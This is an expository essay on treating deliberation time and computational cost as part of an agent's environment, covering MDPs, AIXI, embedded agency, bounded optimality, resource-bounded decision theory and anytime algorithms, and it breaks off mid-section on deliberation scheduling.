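# Deliberation time and computational cost as events inside the environment

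## How standard theory makes thinking free

Deliberation is the computation an agent does to choose an action. A chess player deliberates when she works through the replies to a move, and a robot's processor does something similar when it compares paths for the arm. This computation takes time, energy and memory, and it happens in the physical world. Standard theories of rational choice ignore this, and define the best action for an agent that has already finished thinking.

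An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a piece of software. In their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call an agent rational if it does the right thing, and suggest as a first approximation that the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful. Most of the theory is an attempt to define "most successful" precisely.

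### The loop of observation and action

In the formal model, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, changes in response and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action from what it has perceived. Its utility is a number that measures how well things turn out for it, often the sum of the rewards that the environment returns. Since the agent seldom knows what will follow from an action, it maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. If a win at chess counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then a move that wins six times in ten and loses the other four has an expected utility of 0.2, and the agent should prefer it to any move with a lower expected utility.

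The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The MDP is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, the agent receives the state at each time step and uses it to select an action. One time step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state.

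Between receiving the state and selecting the action, nothing happens. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write out how agent and environment together produce the next state, and the omission becomes easy to see. For a finite set of actions their formula comes to

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a on seeing state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to s′ when action a arrives in state s. The same s stands in both places. So the state that the agent looked at is also the state in which its action takes effect, whether the choice took a microsecond or a year. Ramstedt and Pal call this kind of interaction turn-based: the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until the next observation. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in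 *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, call the pause an unrealistic assumption. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same complaint about physical systems, which go on changing whether or not anyone has decided what to do.

A theorist could represent some thinking time in a standard MDP by putting time into the state and listing "think for another minute" among the actions. Sutton and Barto's chapter permits this, since it allows time steps of any length and purely mental actions, such as choosing what to think about. But the agent still has to choose between thinking for another minute and acting now, and the formula treats that choice as instantaneous, so some computation still goes uncounted. Sutton and Barto also acknowledge that the computing power available in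 a single time step always limits a real agent. They use this limit to explain why agents fall short of the optimal policy, but they don't include it in the definition of that policy.

### Three assumptions and a chess clock

The pause combines three assumptions: that thinking takes no time, uses no resources, and has no effect on the world. These assumptions can fail separately, and each failure damages the theory in a different way. Chess is a useful example because the board does stand still while a player thinks.

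In most serious chess games, each player has a limited amount of time, which a clock counts down only during that player's turns, and a player who runs out normally loses. *Environment types* (2004), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, calls an environment static if it does not change while the agent deliberates, and semidynamic if it does not change but the agent's score does as time passes. Chess without a clock is static, chess with a clock is semidynamic, and driving a taxi is neither.

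Suppose a chess player has five minutes left for her last twenty moves. A sacrifice wins by force, but she would need four minutes to check that it does. In five seconds she could find a quiet move that keeps a small advantage. If thinking took no time, she should play the sacrifice, since no other move has a higher expected utility. But checking it would leave her sixty seconds for nineteen moves, about three seconds each, and she may well lose a won game on time. She could play the sacrifice unchecked, and it would still be the winning move, but she would have no more reason to trust it than the many losing sacrifices that look just like it.

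When a chess player is short of time, ranking moves by position alone no longer tells her how to play. The position still has a best move, but she may run out of time before she finds it. She needs to know which way of choosing a move is best with the time she has left, counting a loss on time as equal to a loss by checkmate. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) describes a skilled speed-chess player as making most moves quickly and saving her time for the critical positions. A theory that ignores thinking time gives her no reason to play like that, since it would have her think every move through to the end.

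Thinking can use up resources even when there is no clock. A chess player with two untimed games on the same day might analyse every line of the morning game for hours, play it beautifully, and then be too tired to see a simple threat in the afternoon. A chess program on a laptop might drain the battery in the same way. Computations that take the same time can also use different amounts of resources. Two machines can return the same move after one second, one using a single processor and the other a thousand. If thinking uses resources, the theorist can no longer work out the best action for each decision separately, because resources used on one decision are not available for the others.

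An example in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows how easy it is to overlook the energy used in making a decision. A battery-powered robot collects empty cans in an office and must choose between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, and going back to recharge. Searching may drain the battery, while waiting does not. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and it receives a penalty of 3. The table of probabilities covers every combination of charge level and action but leaves out the electricity the robot's computer uses to choose. The omission is presumably small for a robot with wheels and an arm, but it would matter more for a machine that uses most of its power for computing.

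The remaining assumption is that thinking doesn't change the world. Suppose the player is well rested, the game is untimed, and her opponent sits across the table. She spends ten minutes on a recapture that looked automatic. Her opponent wonders what she has seen, looks harder, and finds the trap. He would have walked into it if she had made the same move at once. In the standard loop, the environment responds only to the action, so the quick and slow recaptures are the same event. But her opponent also responds to the delay, so a player who knows he is watching has to consider what her thinking gives away. If they played in separate rooms and sent their moves by messenger with no record of the time, her thinking would give nothing away, though it would still tire her.

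### AIXI

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the three assumptions to their limit. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its environment. It considers every such program, discards those that do not fit what it has perceived so far, and gives the shorter of the remaining programs more weight because it treats simpler explanations as more likely. It then considers every course of action it could follow until the end of its life and averages the total reward of each over the remaining programs, using those weights. It takes the first step of the course with the highest average, and repeats the whole calculation when the next observation arrives.

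All of this has to happen between one observation and the next action, and it involves infinitely many programs, so no computer could do it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter measures learning speed in cycles of interaction with the world, so an agent that thinks for a century in each cycle is not penalized.

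The agent's thinking is also hidden from its environment. Hutter models the two as Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and each has a work tape for its own calculations that the other cannot access. The model therefore has no equivalent of the chess opponent who reads his rival's hesitation. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out that, as a result, an environment can make AIXI's reward depend on what AIXI decides, but not on how unsure AIXI was about the decision.

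### Alexei and Emmy

A theory is Cartesian if its agent is separate from the environment and interacts with it only through observations and actions. The word refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard takes the phrase "Cartesian dualist perspective" from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who studied alternatives to that view. Hibbard objects to this view because real agents depend on their environments for resources, and the environment can spy on them, manipulate them and damage them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI Cartesian because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy.

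The alternative is an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on, along with its computer, its memory and its running program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would lead to. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not part of the game.

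Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, without the controller and screen that Alexei has. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of all of it, and she can change herself for better or worse. Demski and Garrabrant add that she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, which most directly explains why her thinking uses time and energy. Alexei's thinking happens outside the game, and he can pause it while he considers his next move. Emmy's thinking is a process in her world, like the weather, so it uses some of that world's time and energy, and others may notice it.

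A model can account for thinking time even if the agent, unlike Emmy, is separate from its environment. In the model that Muppidi and colleagues use, for example, the environment moves forward one frame at regular intervals whether or not the agent has an action ready. A theorist could add a limited supply of energy in the same way. The effects of thinking on the world are harder to add, because the theorist has to know in advance which by-products matter (the length of a pause, say) and write each of them into the model as something the environment can respond to. Any by-product she leaves out has no effect in the model. A full description of an embedded agent needs no such list, since the thinking is already among the events described. But such descriptions are far too large for anyone to write down, and Demski and Garrabrant concede that they do not yet know what it means for an agent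 like Emmy to choose the best action.

### What the idealisation is good for

Hutter starts from unlimited computing power on purpose, and he has a good argument for it. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess becomes trivial, because a program can search every line to the end. Driving a car and surviving in the wild do not become trivial, because nobody has stated precisely what the program should compute. The assumption thus separates the problem of specifying which action is best from the problem of finding it in time, which a real machine faces together. The first seems to be a real problem even for an agent with unlimited time.

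Judging whether a player's four minutes of analysis were worthwhile also requires a measure of how much better the resulting move is than the one she would have played immediately. Expected utility provides that measure. Demski and Garrabrant want to get beyond AIXI, but they say that AIXI gives them a feeling of really understanding how Alexei works, and that they would like to understand Emmy equally well.

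In some settings, the environment does stay still while the agent thinks. Ramstedt and Pal grant that the MDP suits board games and other turn-based problems. Elsewhere, engineers often make it fit by pausing a simulated environment while the agent chooses, or by making the choice so fast that hardly anything changes in the meantime. A controller that responds in a millisecond to a process that drifts over minutes can ignore its thinking time and lose almost nothing. So can a player of untimed chess, provided that thinking for a long time doesn't tire her or reveal anything to her opponent.

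How harmless it is to assume that thinking is free depends on how much thinking the best action requires, as well as on how much the environment changes while the agent thinks. In backgammon, as in chess, the position stays the same while a player thinks. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto's chapter estimates that the fastest computers of its day would need thousands of years to compute the optimal policy.

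## Agent functions, agent programs and bounded optimality

A chess player who is short of time has to think about which move is best and also about how to choose one. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished these two concerns in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the conditions the agent faces, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. According to Simon, economists had mostly studied the first and psychologists the second, with little contact between them.

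One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins, minerals and calories. Given the prices, there is one right answer, the same for every shopper, so an economist can work out what a rational shopper buys without knowing anything about how people think. To study procedural rationality, the economist would have to look at how the shopper finds the diet and how much work the method takes.

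The diet problem takes little computing, because a standard algorithm solves it. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, takes much more. A shortest trip always exists, and a planner could find it by listing every trip. But twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost two years. Simon sees no point in prescribing the best solution if no procedure finds it with an acceptable amount of computing. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of good procedures. Cleverer methods solve the twenty-city problem much faster than listing does, which supports his view that the choice of procedure matters.

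Simon also describes the procedures people use. Strong chess players seldom look at as many as 100 branches before they move. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, follow up a few promising lines, and stop when a move seems good enough, which he calls satisficing. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he had set himself the task of replacing "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have.

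Simon's account describes how people cope, but it leaves open how well an agent with limited computing power could do. Russell and Subramanian make this objection in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They say that Simon could calculate the best standard of "good enough" for certain problems, but that he held the rest of the agent's design fixed, whereas they wanted to define the best design.

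### Functions and programs

Their definition depends on the distinction between agent functions and agent programs, which Russell and Norvig explain in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook. An agent's percept is whatever its sensors deliver at a given moment. The agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to the action it takes. The agent program is the code that produces this behaviour, and the architecture is the machine that runs the code.

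The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. Written as a table, this agent function needs a row for every possible history of percepts, so the table grows without limit as the cleaner runs for longer. A program that produces the same behaviour needs only a few lines.

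A programmer could also store the whole table and have the machine look up each action. The agent function would be the same, but the program would be useless for complicated tasks. A table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Someone who knows only the agent function can't tell whether a machine has enough memory for a program that produces it, or how long the program would take to run.

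Russell and Norvig mostly leave running time aside in this chapter, but they note that an agent that hasn't decided yet has in effect decided to do nothing if the environment can change while it deliberates.

Russell and Subramanian build this remark into their definitions. Time runs in ticks, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent function f gives an action A for every tick, and the environment's state X moves forward at every tick:

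A(t) = f(O(0), O(1), …, O(t))

X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t))

Here O(t) is the percept at tick t, which depends on the state X(t), and fₑ is the rule by which the environment changes. The architecture M runs the program l for one tick at a time:

(I(t+1), A(t)) = M(l, I(t), O(t))

where I is the program's internal state, meaning the contents of its memory. In one tick, M can carry out only a finite number of instructions. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, M puts out a null action, or repeats the previous action if the programmer wrote the program that way. Running l on M against every possible sequence of percepts yields an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M).

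Suppose an automated taxi needs three ticks to recognise a red light. Its agent function gives a null action after one or two red images and "brake" after three. The taxi is responding to the image from the first tick, so it brakes even if the light turns green at the third. The function has no entry for "thinking" and shows only that the taxi does nothing for two ticks and then brakes, which is also all that other drivers see.

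In the standard loop of observation and action, the environment does not change while the agent computes its next action. Here the environment takes a step at every tick, so thinking takes time. The environment also receives null actions like any others and can respond to them, so the model can include the chess opponent who grows suspicious during a ten-minute pause. Heat and battery drain are harder to include, because the program affects the environment only through its actions. Nothing in the environment can slow M down or rewrite it either, so the architecture is still outside the environment.

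### Feasible and computable

Every program has an agent function, but many agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian call those that do have one feasible:

Feasible(M) = { f | f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output. The function is feasible on a machine M if some program running on M returns the right output at the right tick. Take the agent function that answers every chess move with the best reply one second later. A program with unlimited time could find that reply, so the choice of move is computable. But no program on an ordinary computer could find it within a second in every position, so the function is not feasible on that machine. More functions are feasible on a faster machine, but which functions are computable doesn't depend on the machine's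 speed.

Confusing the two leads to a mistake about what a perfect chess program would be. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer playing tournament games against human grandmasters. The perfect player is the agent function that wins the most points on average against those opponents, under tournament rules, with the clock running. A programmer might hope to produce it with a minimax program, which assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply, searches every line to the end of the game, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Every move the program eventually returned would be correct.

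On a slow machine, though, the minimax program's agent function outputs a very long run of null actions. A mechanical chess clock has a flag that falls when a player's time is up. The fall of the flag is a percept, and a good player would take account of it or, better, move before it happened. The minimax program ignores it and keeps searching after it has lost on time.

### Four notions of rationality

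Russell and Subramanian sort the definitions of rational behaviour by what they ask the agent to optimise.

Perfect rationality is the familiar standard of maximising expected utility at every instant. In symbols, the agent function of a perfectly rational agent is

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

where **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, V(f, **E**) is the average utility that f achieves over them, and "argmax" picks out the f for which V is highest. The maximum runs over all agent functions, whether or not any machine could produce them on time.

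Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. The minimax program satisfies this, although it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian think that much of artificial intelligence had aimed at calculative rationality and then relied on trial and error to speed up its programs. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

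Metalevel rationality, which Russell and Subramanian identify with the statistician I. J. Good's type II rationality, takes into account the time and computation that deliberation uses. For each decision, the agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action. A chess program with a fixed time per move would examine exactly the positions that led it to the best move it could reach in that time. But the definition doesn't count the work of identifying those positions, which may be harder than choosing the move.

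Bounded optimality moves the maximum to programs. A bounded-optimal agent on architecture M runs the program

l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, **E**)

where l ranges over the programs that M can run, and V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility of the agent function that l produces on M. If a program spends time deciding what to think about, the environment moves on during those ticks as well, and V goes down accordingly. So this definition needs no separate account of the cost of managing one's own thinking. It also judges a program over all the situations it may meet. A crude rule for cutting off a chess search looks like a mistake in any single position where a longer search would have found a better move, yet it may belong to the best program for a whole tournament.

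Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and finite memory always has a best program, because it can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them does as well as any other. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of memory, which can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one, which they have not identified, has the best expected score under tournament conditions.

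### The best program against a deadline

The proofs use a much simpler machine. It faces a series of decisions, each starting afresh. Its program is a list of rules, which are procedures that each recommend an action. The designer knows only a rule's running time t in seconds and its quality q, the average reward from following its recommendation. The machine runs the rules in order on the same input and keeps the recommendation of the completed rule with the highest q. It acts on that recommendation when the deadline arrives or the list ends.

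The best list depends on how time matters, and Russell and Subramanian treat three cases. If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the program's value by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting outside, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct. In both cases, the designer can compare the rules in advance, so there is no reason for the machine to run more than one.

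In the remaining case, the deadline comes at a random moment that the agent doesn't know in advance, but the agent perceives the deadline when it comes and can still act at once. A list of several rules can then beat any single rule, because a quick rule gives the machine an action to fall back on while a slower one is running. If nothing announces the deadline, the agent might keep deliberating after it has passed, like an author who polishes a paper until someone else publishes the result. Russell and Subramanian leave this problem aside.

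The value of a list is easy to calculate if its rules stand in order of increasing quality, and Russell and Subramanian prove that some best list always has this order. Each completed rule raises the quality of the available answer, and the improvement counts only if the deadline hasn't already come. So the value is

V = Σᵢ (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁) · (1 − P(Tᵢ))

where Tᵢ is the time at which rule i finishes, P(Tᵢ) is the probability that the deadline has come by then, and q₀ is 0.

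Their example has three rules: one with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, one with quality 0.5 that takes 5, and one with quality 0.7 that takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Run in order, the rules finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, when the chances that the deadline is still to come are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Multiplying each rule's gain in quality over the previous one by the matching chance gives a total value of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.25.

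The table compares this with running each rule alone. It also gives the values for a deadline at exactly 6 seconds and for a cost of 0.05 per second with no deadline.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 per second | Deadline between 0 and 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule alone | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
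| All three in order | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

With 6 seconds available, the 5-second rule is best, and running the 2-second rule first would make it finish one second late. With a penalty of 0.05 per second and no deadline, the 7-second rule is best, with a net value of 0.35, because its extra quality outweighs the penalty for the extra time. Running all three rules incurs a penalty of 14 × 0.05 = 0.70, which equals the value of the best answer.

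Under the random deadline, the whole list only ties with the 5-second rule, because each rule's quality happens to be 0.1 per second of running time. Running the 2-second rule first adds 0.2 if the deadline falls while the 5-second rule is running, which happens half the time. It also delays the better answer by 2 seconds, which loses 0.5 in the fifth of cases where the deadline falls during that delay. The gain and the loss both average 0.1. If the 2-second rule had a quality of 0.3, the two rules together would have an average quality of 0.30 and would beat every rule on its own. Running a quick rule first helps if it has a higher quality per second than the slower rule that follows.

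A designer with many rules can't compare every list, because forty rules allow 2⁴⁰ lists, about a trillion, even when the rules must appear in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian avoid this with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. For each rule and each possible finishing time, the algorithm records the highest value of any list that ends with that rule at that time, and it builds each entry from earlier ones. The number of steps is proportional to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. For some kinds of random deadline, including one that is equally likely to fall at any moment, the number of steps doesn't depend on L and grows only as n² or n³.

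### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends it to the right bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the deadline for sorting each one is the arrival of the next, because a letter still under the scanner would jam the machine. An existing sorter used a single neural network (a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples) on a chip. Russell and Subramanian asked whether several networks run in sequence on the same hardware would do better.

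They gave the designer forty networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40. They assumed that a network with running time t reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). That is 59 per cent for t = 1, 83 per cent for t = 2 and 99 per cent for t = 5, so the first units of running time add the most accuracy. They also included a rule that takes no time and sends a letter to a reject bin if no network has finished reading it. The score combined accuracy, the share of rejected letters and the speed of sorting.

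The best sequence of networks was compared with three simpler programs. One used the best single network, another used a network with a running time equal to the average gap between letters, and the third used a network slow enough to be accurate but quick enough to finish nine times out of ten. Each of them could also reject letters. The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher without any extra computing power. When letters came more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them.

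A network that took exactly as long as the average gap between letters did as well as the best single network when letters came very fast, but far worse when the average gap was longer than five seconds. Russell and Subramanian also kept the average gap at 20 seconds and varied how irregular the gaps were. The score of the best sequence hardly changed, while its lead over the best single network grew with the irregularity. They suggest that an agent with limited computing power should have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated, so that it has something to do when an unexpected demand arrives.

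The 7 per cent figure comes from the simulation, and no post office tested it. It depends on the assumed accuracy curve and on how the score weighs a rejected letter against a misread one. It is provable only that the best sequence never does worse than the best single rule, because a single rule is also a sequence. How much better it does depends on the particular machine and its letters.

### Charging for computation

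Bounded optimality limits the agent to programs that a given machine can run. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) contrasts two ways of handling computation in game theory. The first, which it traces to Ariel Rubinstein, lets the agent compute as much as it likes but lowers its utility for doing so. The second, which it traces to Abraham Neyman, limits how much the agent can compute but does not lower its utility for computing.

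Neyman's theorem shows that limiting players' memory can change how they should play a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. If players with unlimited reasoning ability play a known number of rounds, they betray each other throughout. Each expects betrayal in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. As Russell and Subramanian report, Neyman's theorem replaces these players with finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian count this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead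 of speed.

Halpern and colleagues apply both approaches to a single agent. In the version where computation can lower utility, the agent chooses a Turing machine, in effect any algorithm. Each machine has a complexity on each input, which might be its running time, the memory it uses, its size, or how hard the machine is to think of. The agent's utility depends on both its action and this complexity. The agent picks the machine with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs about the world and about how the machine will perform.

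In one example from Halpern and colleagues, someone shows an agent a number and asks if it is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. If thinking took no time or other resources, nobody would pass. The agent could also choose between two machines that do no work, one that always prints "prime" and one that always prints "not prime". One of them is certainly right, but the agent doesn't know which. They therefore give the agent probabilities for whether the number is prime and for how long a given test will run, although both are mathematical facts.

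Their formal version uses smaller payoffs: 10 for a right answer and 1 for a pass, minus a penalty of 10 if the machine takes more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million. Suppose the agent is sure that a certain test is always right and thinks it has a 2/3 probability of finishing within the limit. Running the test to the end has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7. Running it and passing just before the limit if it hasn't finished gives 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1, which is 7. Passing at once gives 1. The best of these machines therefore tries the test and passes if time is about to run out, much as a person would.

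A charge of this kind works like Russell and Subramanian's fixed cost per second, and a charge that jumps at 2²⁰ steps works like a deadline. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the cost of a second of thinking comes from what happens in the environment during that second, so the designer finds the cost by studying the environment. Halpern and colleagues instead write the cost into the utility function themselves, which lets them charge for effort that causes no delay. It also gives them a great deal of freedom in choosing the cost, which they use in their treatment of human biases.

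In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) discuss a study of Harvard University staff who could join new health plans. Older professors who already had a plan joined the new ones much less often than new professors did. Halpern and Pass explain this by a cost for analysing each plan, so a professor who is fairly happy with her plan may reasonably decide not to study the others. The same study found that people are sometimes even more likely to keep what they have when there are more alternatives. Halpern and Pass explain this by adding a starting cost that rises with the number of alternatives. People may well have such a cost, but a theorist who can adjust the cost of thinking to fit the behaviour can make many behaviours look optimal, so the explanation needs some independent measure of the cost.

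Cognitive scientists use both descriptions in resource-rational analysis, which studies human thought as a good use of limited resources. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as putting cognitive costs into the agent's utility function, and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it as optimality under constraints. The difference is often small in practice, since a limit on a resource and a suitable penalty for using it can lead to the same choice.

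### Who pays for finding the program

Bounded optimality includes all the time a program spends deliberating, but not the work of finding the program. It is defined by comparing all the programs that the machine can run, without accounting for the computation this would take, just as perfect rationality leaves out the computation needed to choose an action. Simon's complaint about the travelling salesman seems to apply here. The best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer exists, and the computer could run it, but no known procedure would find it with an acceptable amount of work.

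Halpern and colleagues have a partial answer, because the computational cost they assign to a machine can include how hard the machine is to think of. Their agent will then prefer an obvious algorithm to a slightly better one that nobody would think of. But it still has to compare all the machines and their costs before it chooses, and that comparison has no cost in their model.

Russell and Subramanian's results on lists of rules assume that the designer already has the rules and knows their qualities. Theorem 7 weakens that assumption through learning. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm uses a series of training decisions and their rewards to pick a rule that does nearly as well as the best rule with that running time, and to estimate the chosen rule's quality. The designer then applies the earlier methods to the learned rules as if the estimates were correct.

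By the theorem, if each learned rule falls short of the best one by at most ε, and each estimate of quality is wrong by at most ε_q, then the finished program is worse than the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. The ε comes from the imperfect rules. The error in the estimates counts twice because the designer may undervalue the list she should have chosen and overvalue the one she chose. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04.

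This holds with a probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program, δ is the chance that a learned rule is worse than promised, and δ_q is the chance that an estimate is worse than promised. With three rules and a chance of 0.01 for each kind of failure, the probability is above 0.94. The number of training decisions needed grows only moderately (polynomially) as the designer asks for smaller errors or allows more complex rules. So the designer can get close to the best program without being given it, using a procedure of known reliability.

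The reply works well for something like the mail sorter. Choosing the best list from forty networks with a total running time of 820 takes on the order of 40² × 820 steps, or about 1.3 million. The designer does this once, on another computer, before the sorter handles any mail. Training the networks takes far more work, but she can spread that work over all the letters the machine will ever sort. Even if she counted all of it, she would probably build the same sorter.

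The reply is much weaker for large programs. Theorem 7 concerns lists of separate rules, where each run of the machine is a fresh decision and a rule's quality is a single number. It doesn't show how to find the best chess program. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for a larger space of programs, and they propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if it would match the best program on a machine faster by some constant factor. The looser standard makes good programs easier to build and recognise, but, like the strict one, it doesn't count the computation needed to find them.

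The objection is strongest when the agent has to improve itself while it works. In Theorem 7, the learning algorithm is outside the agent. It doesn't use the agent's processor, and no deadlines pass while it runs. The theorem doesn't count rewards lost during training. It also assumes that later decisions will be of the same kind as those in training, whereas an agent that learns on the job may change what it meets next. A sorter that trained its own networks between letters would have less time to read them. Russell and Subramanian leave open how bounded optimality applies to an agent that contains its own learning component. They expect that such an agent, if its program is too small, will have no stable best design and will have to rewrite itself whenever its current program becomes obsolete.

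## Algorithms that can be interrupted at any time

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter runs a quick network before the slower ones, so it has an answer ready if the next letter comes early. But each network produces nothing until it finishes. Many algorithms improve their answer a little at a time and can return the current version at any time.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, argued for methods that can be interrupted at any time, an approach he came to call flexible computation. He complained that computer scientists almost always studied how long an algorithm takes to finish, as if an unfinished result were worthless. He wanted to know how good an answer it could give in the time available. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term "anytime algorithms" for algorithms that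 return some answer whenever they stop and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. They also wanted these algorithms to be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead.

Iterative deepening, used in chess programs, is a simple example. The program looks one move ahead and notes the best move. Then it starts again and looks two moves ahead, then three, and so on. When it has to move, it plays the best move from the deepest search it has completed. Repeating the shallower searches adds fairly little time. If each search takes five times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together take only a quarter as long as the latest one.

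### Performance profiles

An algorithm's performance profile is the expected quality of its answer as a function of its running time. A designer can measure it by running the algorithm on many sample problems, recording the quality of the answer at regular intervals, and averaging.

Horvitz uses profiles to choose between methods. In his example, a patient in intensive care has breathing problems, and a computer has to estimate the probability of a condition before it decides on a costly treatment. One method runs random simulations and becomes very precise given enough time. Another gives a rough estimate sooner by leaving out the less important parts of the medical model, but improves less afterwards. Horvitz multiplies the value of each estimate by a factor that falls as the patient waits. When delay is moderately harmful, the simulations are the better choice. If the patient suddenly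 shows signs of too little oxygen, the factor falls faster and the simplified model becomes the better choice, although neither profile has changed. Horvitz drew the profiles as illustrations and did not measure them.

A profile averaged over all problems may be a poor guide to a particular problem. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993), in *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, encountered this with a simulated robot that had to find its way around one floor of a university building. With 166 locations and four directions to face, the robot could be in 664 states. The planner worked out good actions for a small set of these states and used simple reflexes for the others. Then it repeatedly enlarged the set and improved the plan.

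To decide how many states to add in each round, Dean and colleagues collected statistics from 380,000 data points. They found that predicting the improvement required both the size of the current set and the estimated value of the current plan. In each round, the planner looked up both numbers and added the number of states expected to give the most improvement per unit of computing time.

An agent can monitor an interruptible algorithm by checking how good its answer is so far and predicting how much it will improve with more time. Suppose a route planner usually needs five seconds to get within 10 per cent of the shortest route, and this time it is within 3 per cent after two seconds. The average performance profile, which gives the expected quality after each amount of time, suggests running for three more seconds. A prediction based on the current quality would show little left to gain.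 But the planner can make such a prediction only if it can estimate how close it is to the shortest route without knowing that route, and checking also takes time.

### Dividing time among several algorithms

Dean and Boddy describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. If several objects are in view, it has to divide its thinking time among them, which Dean and Boddy call deliberation scheduling.

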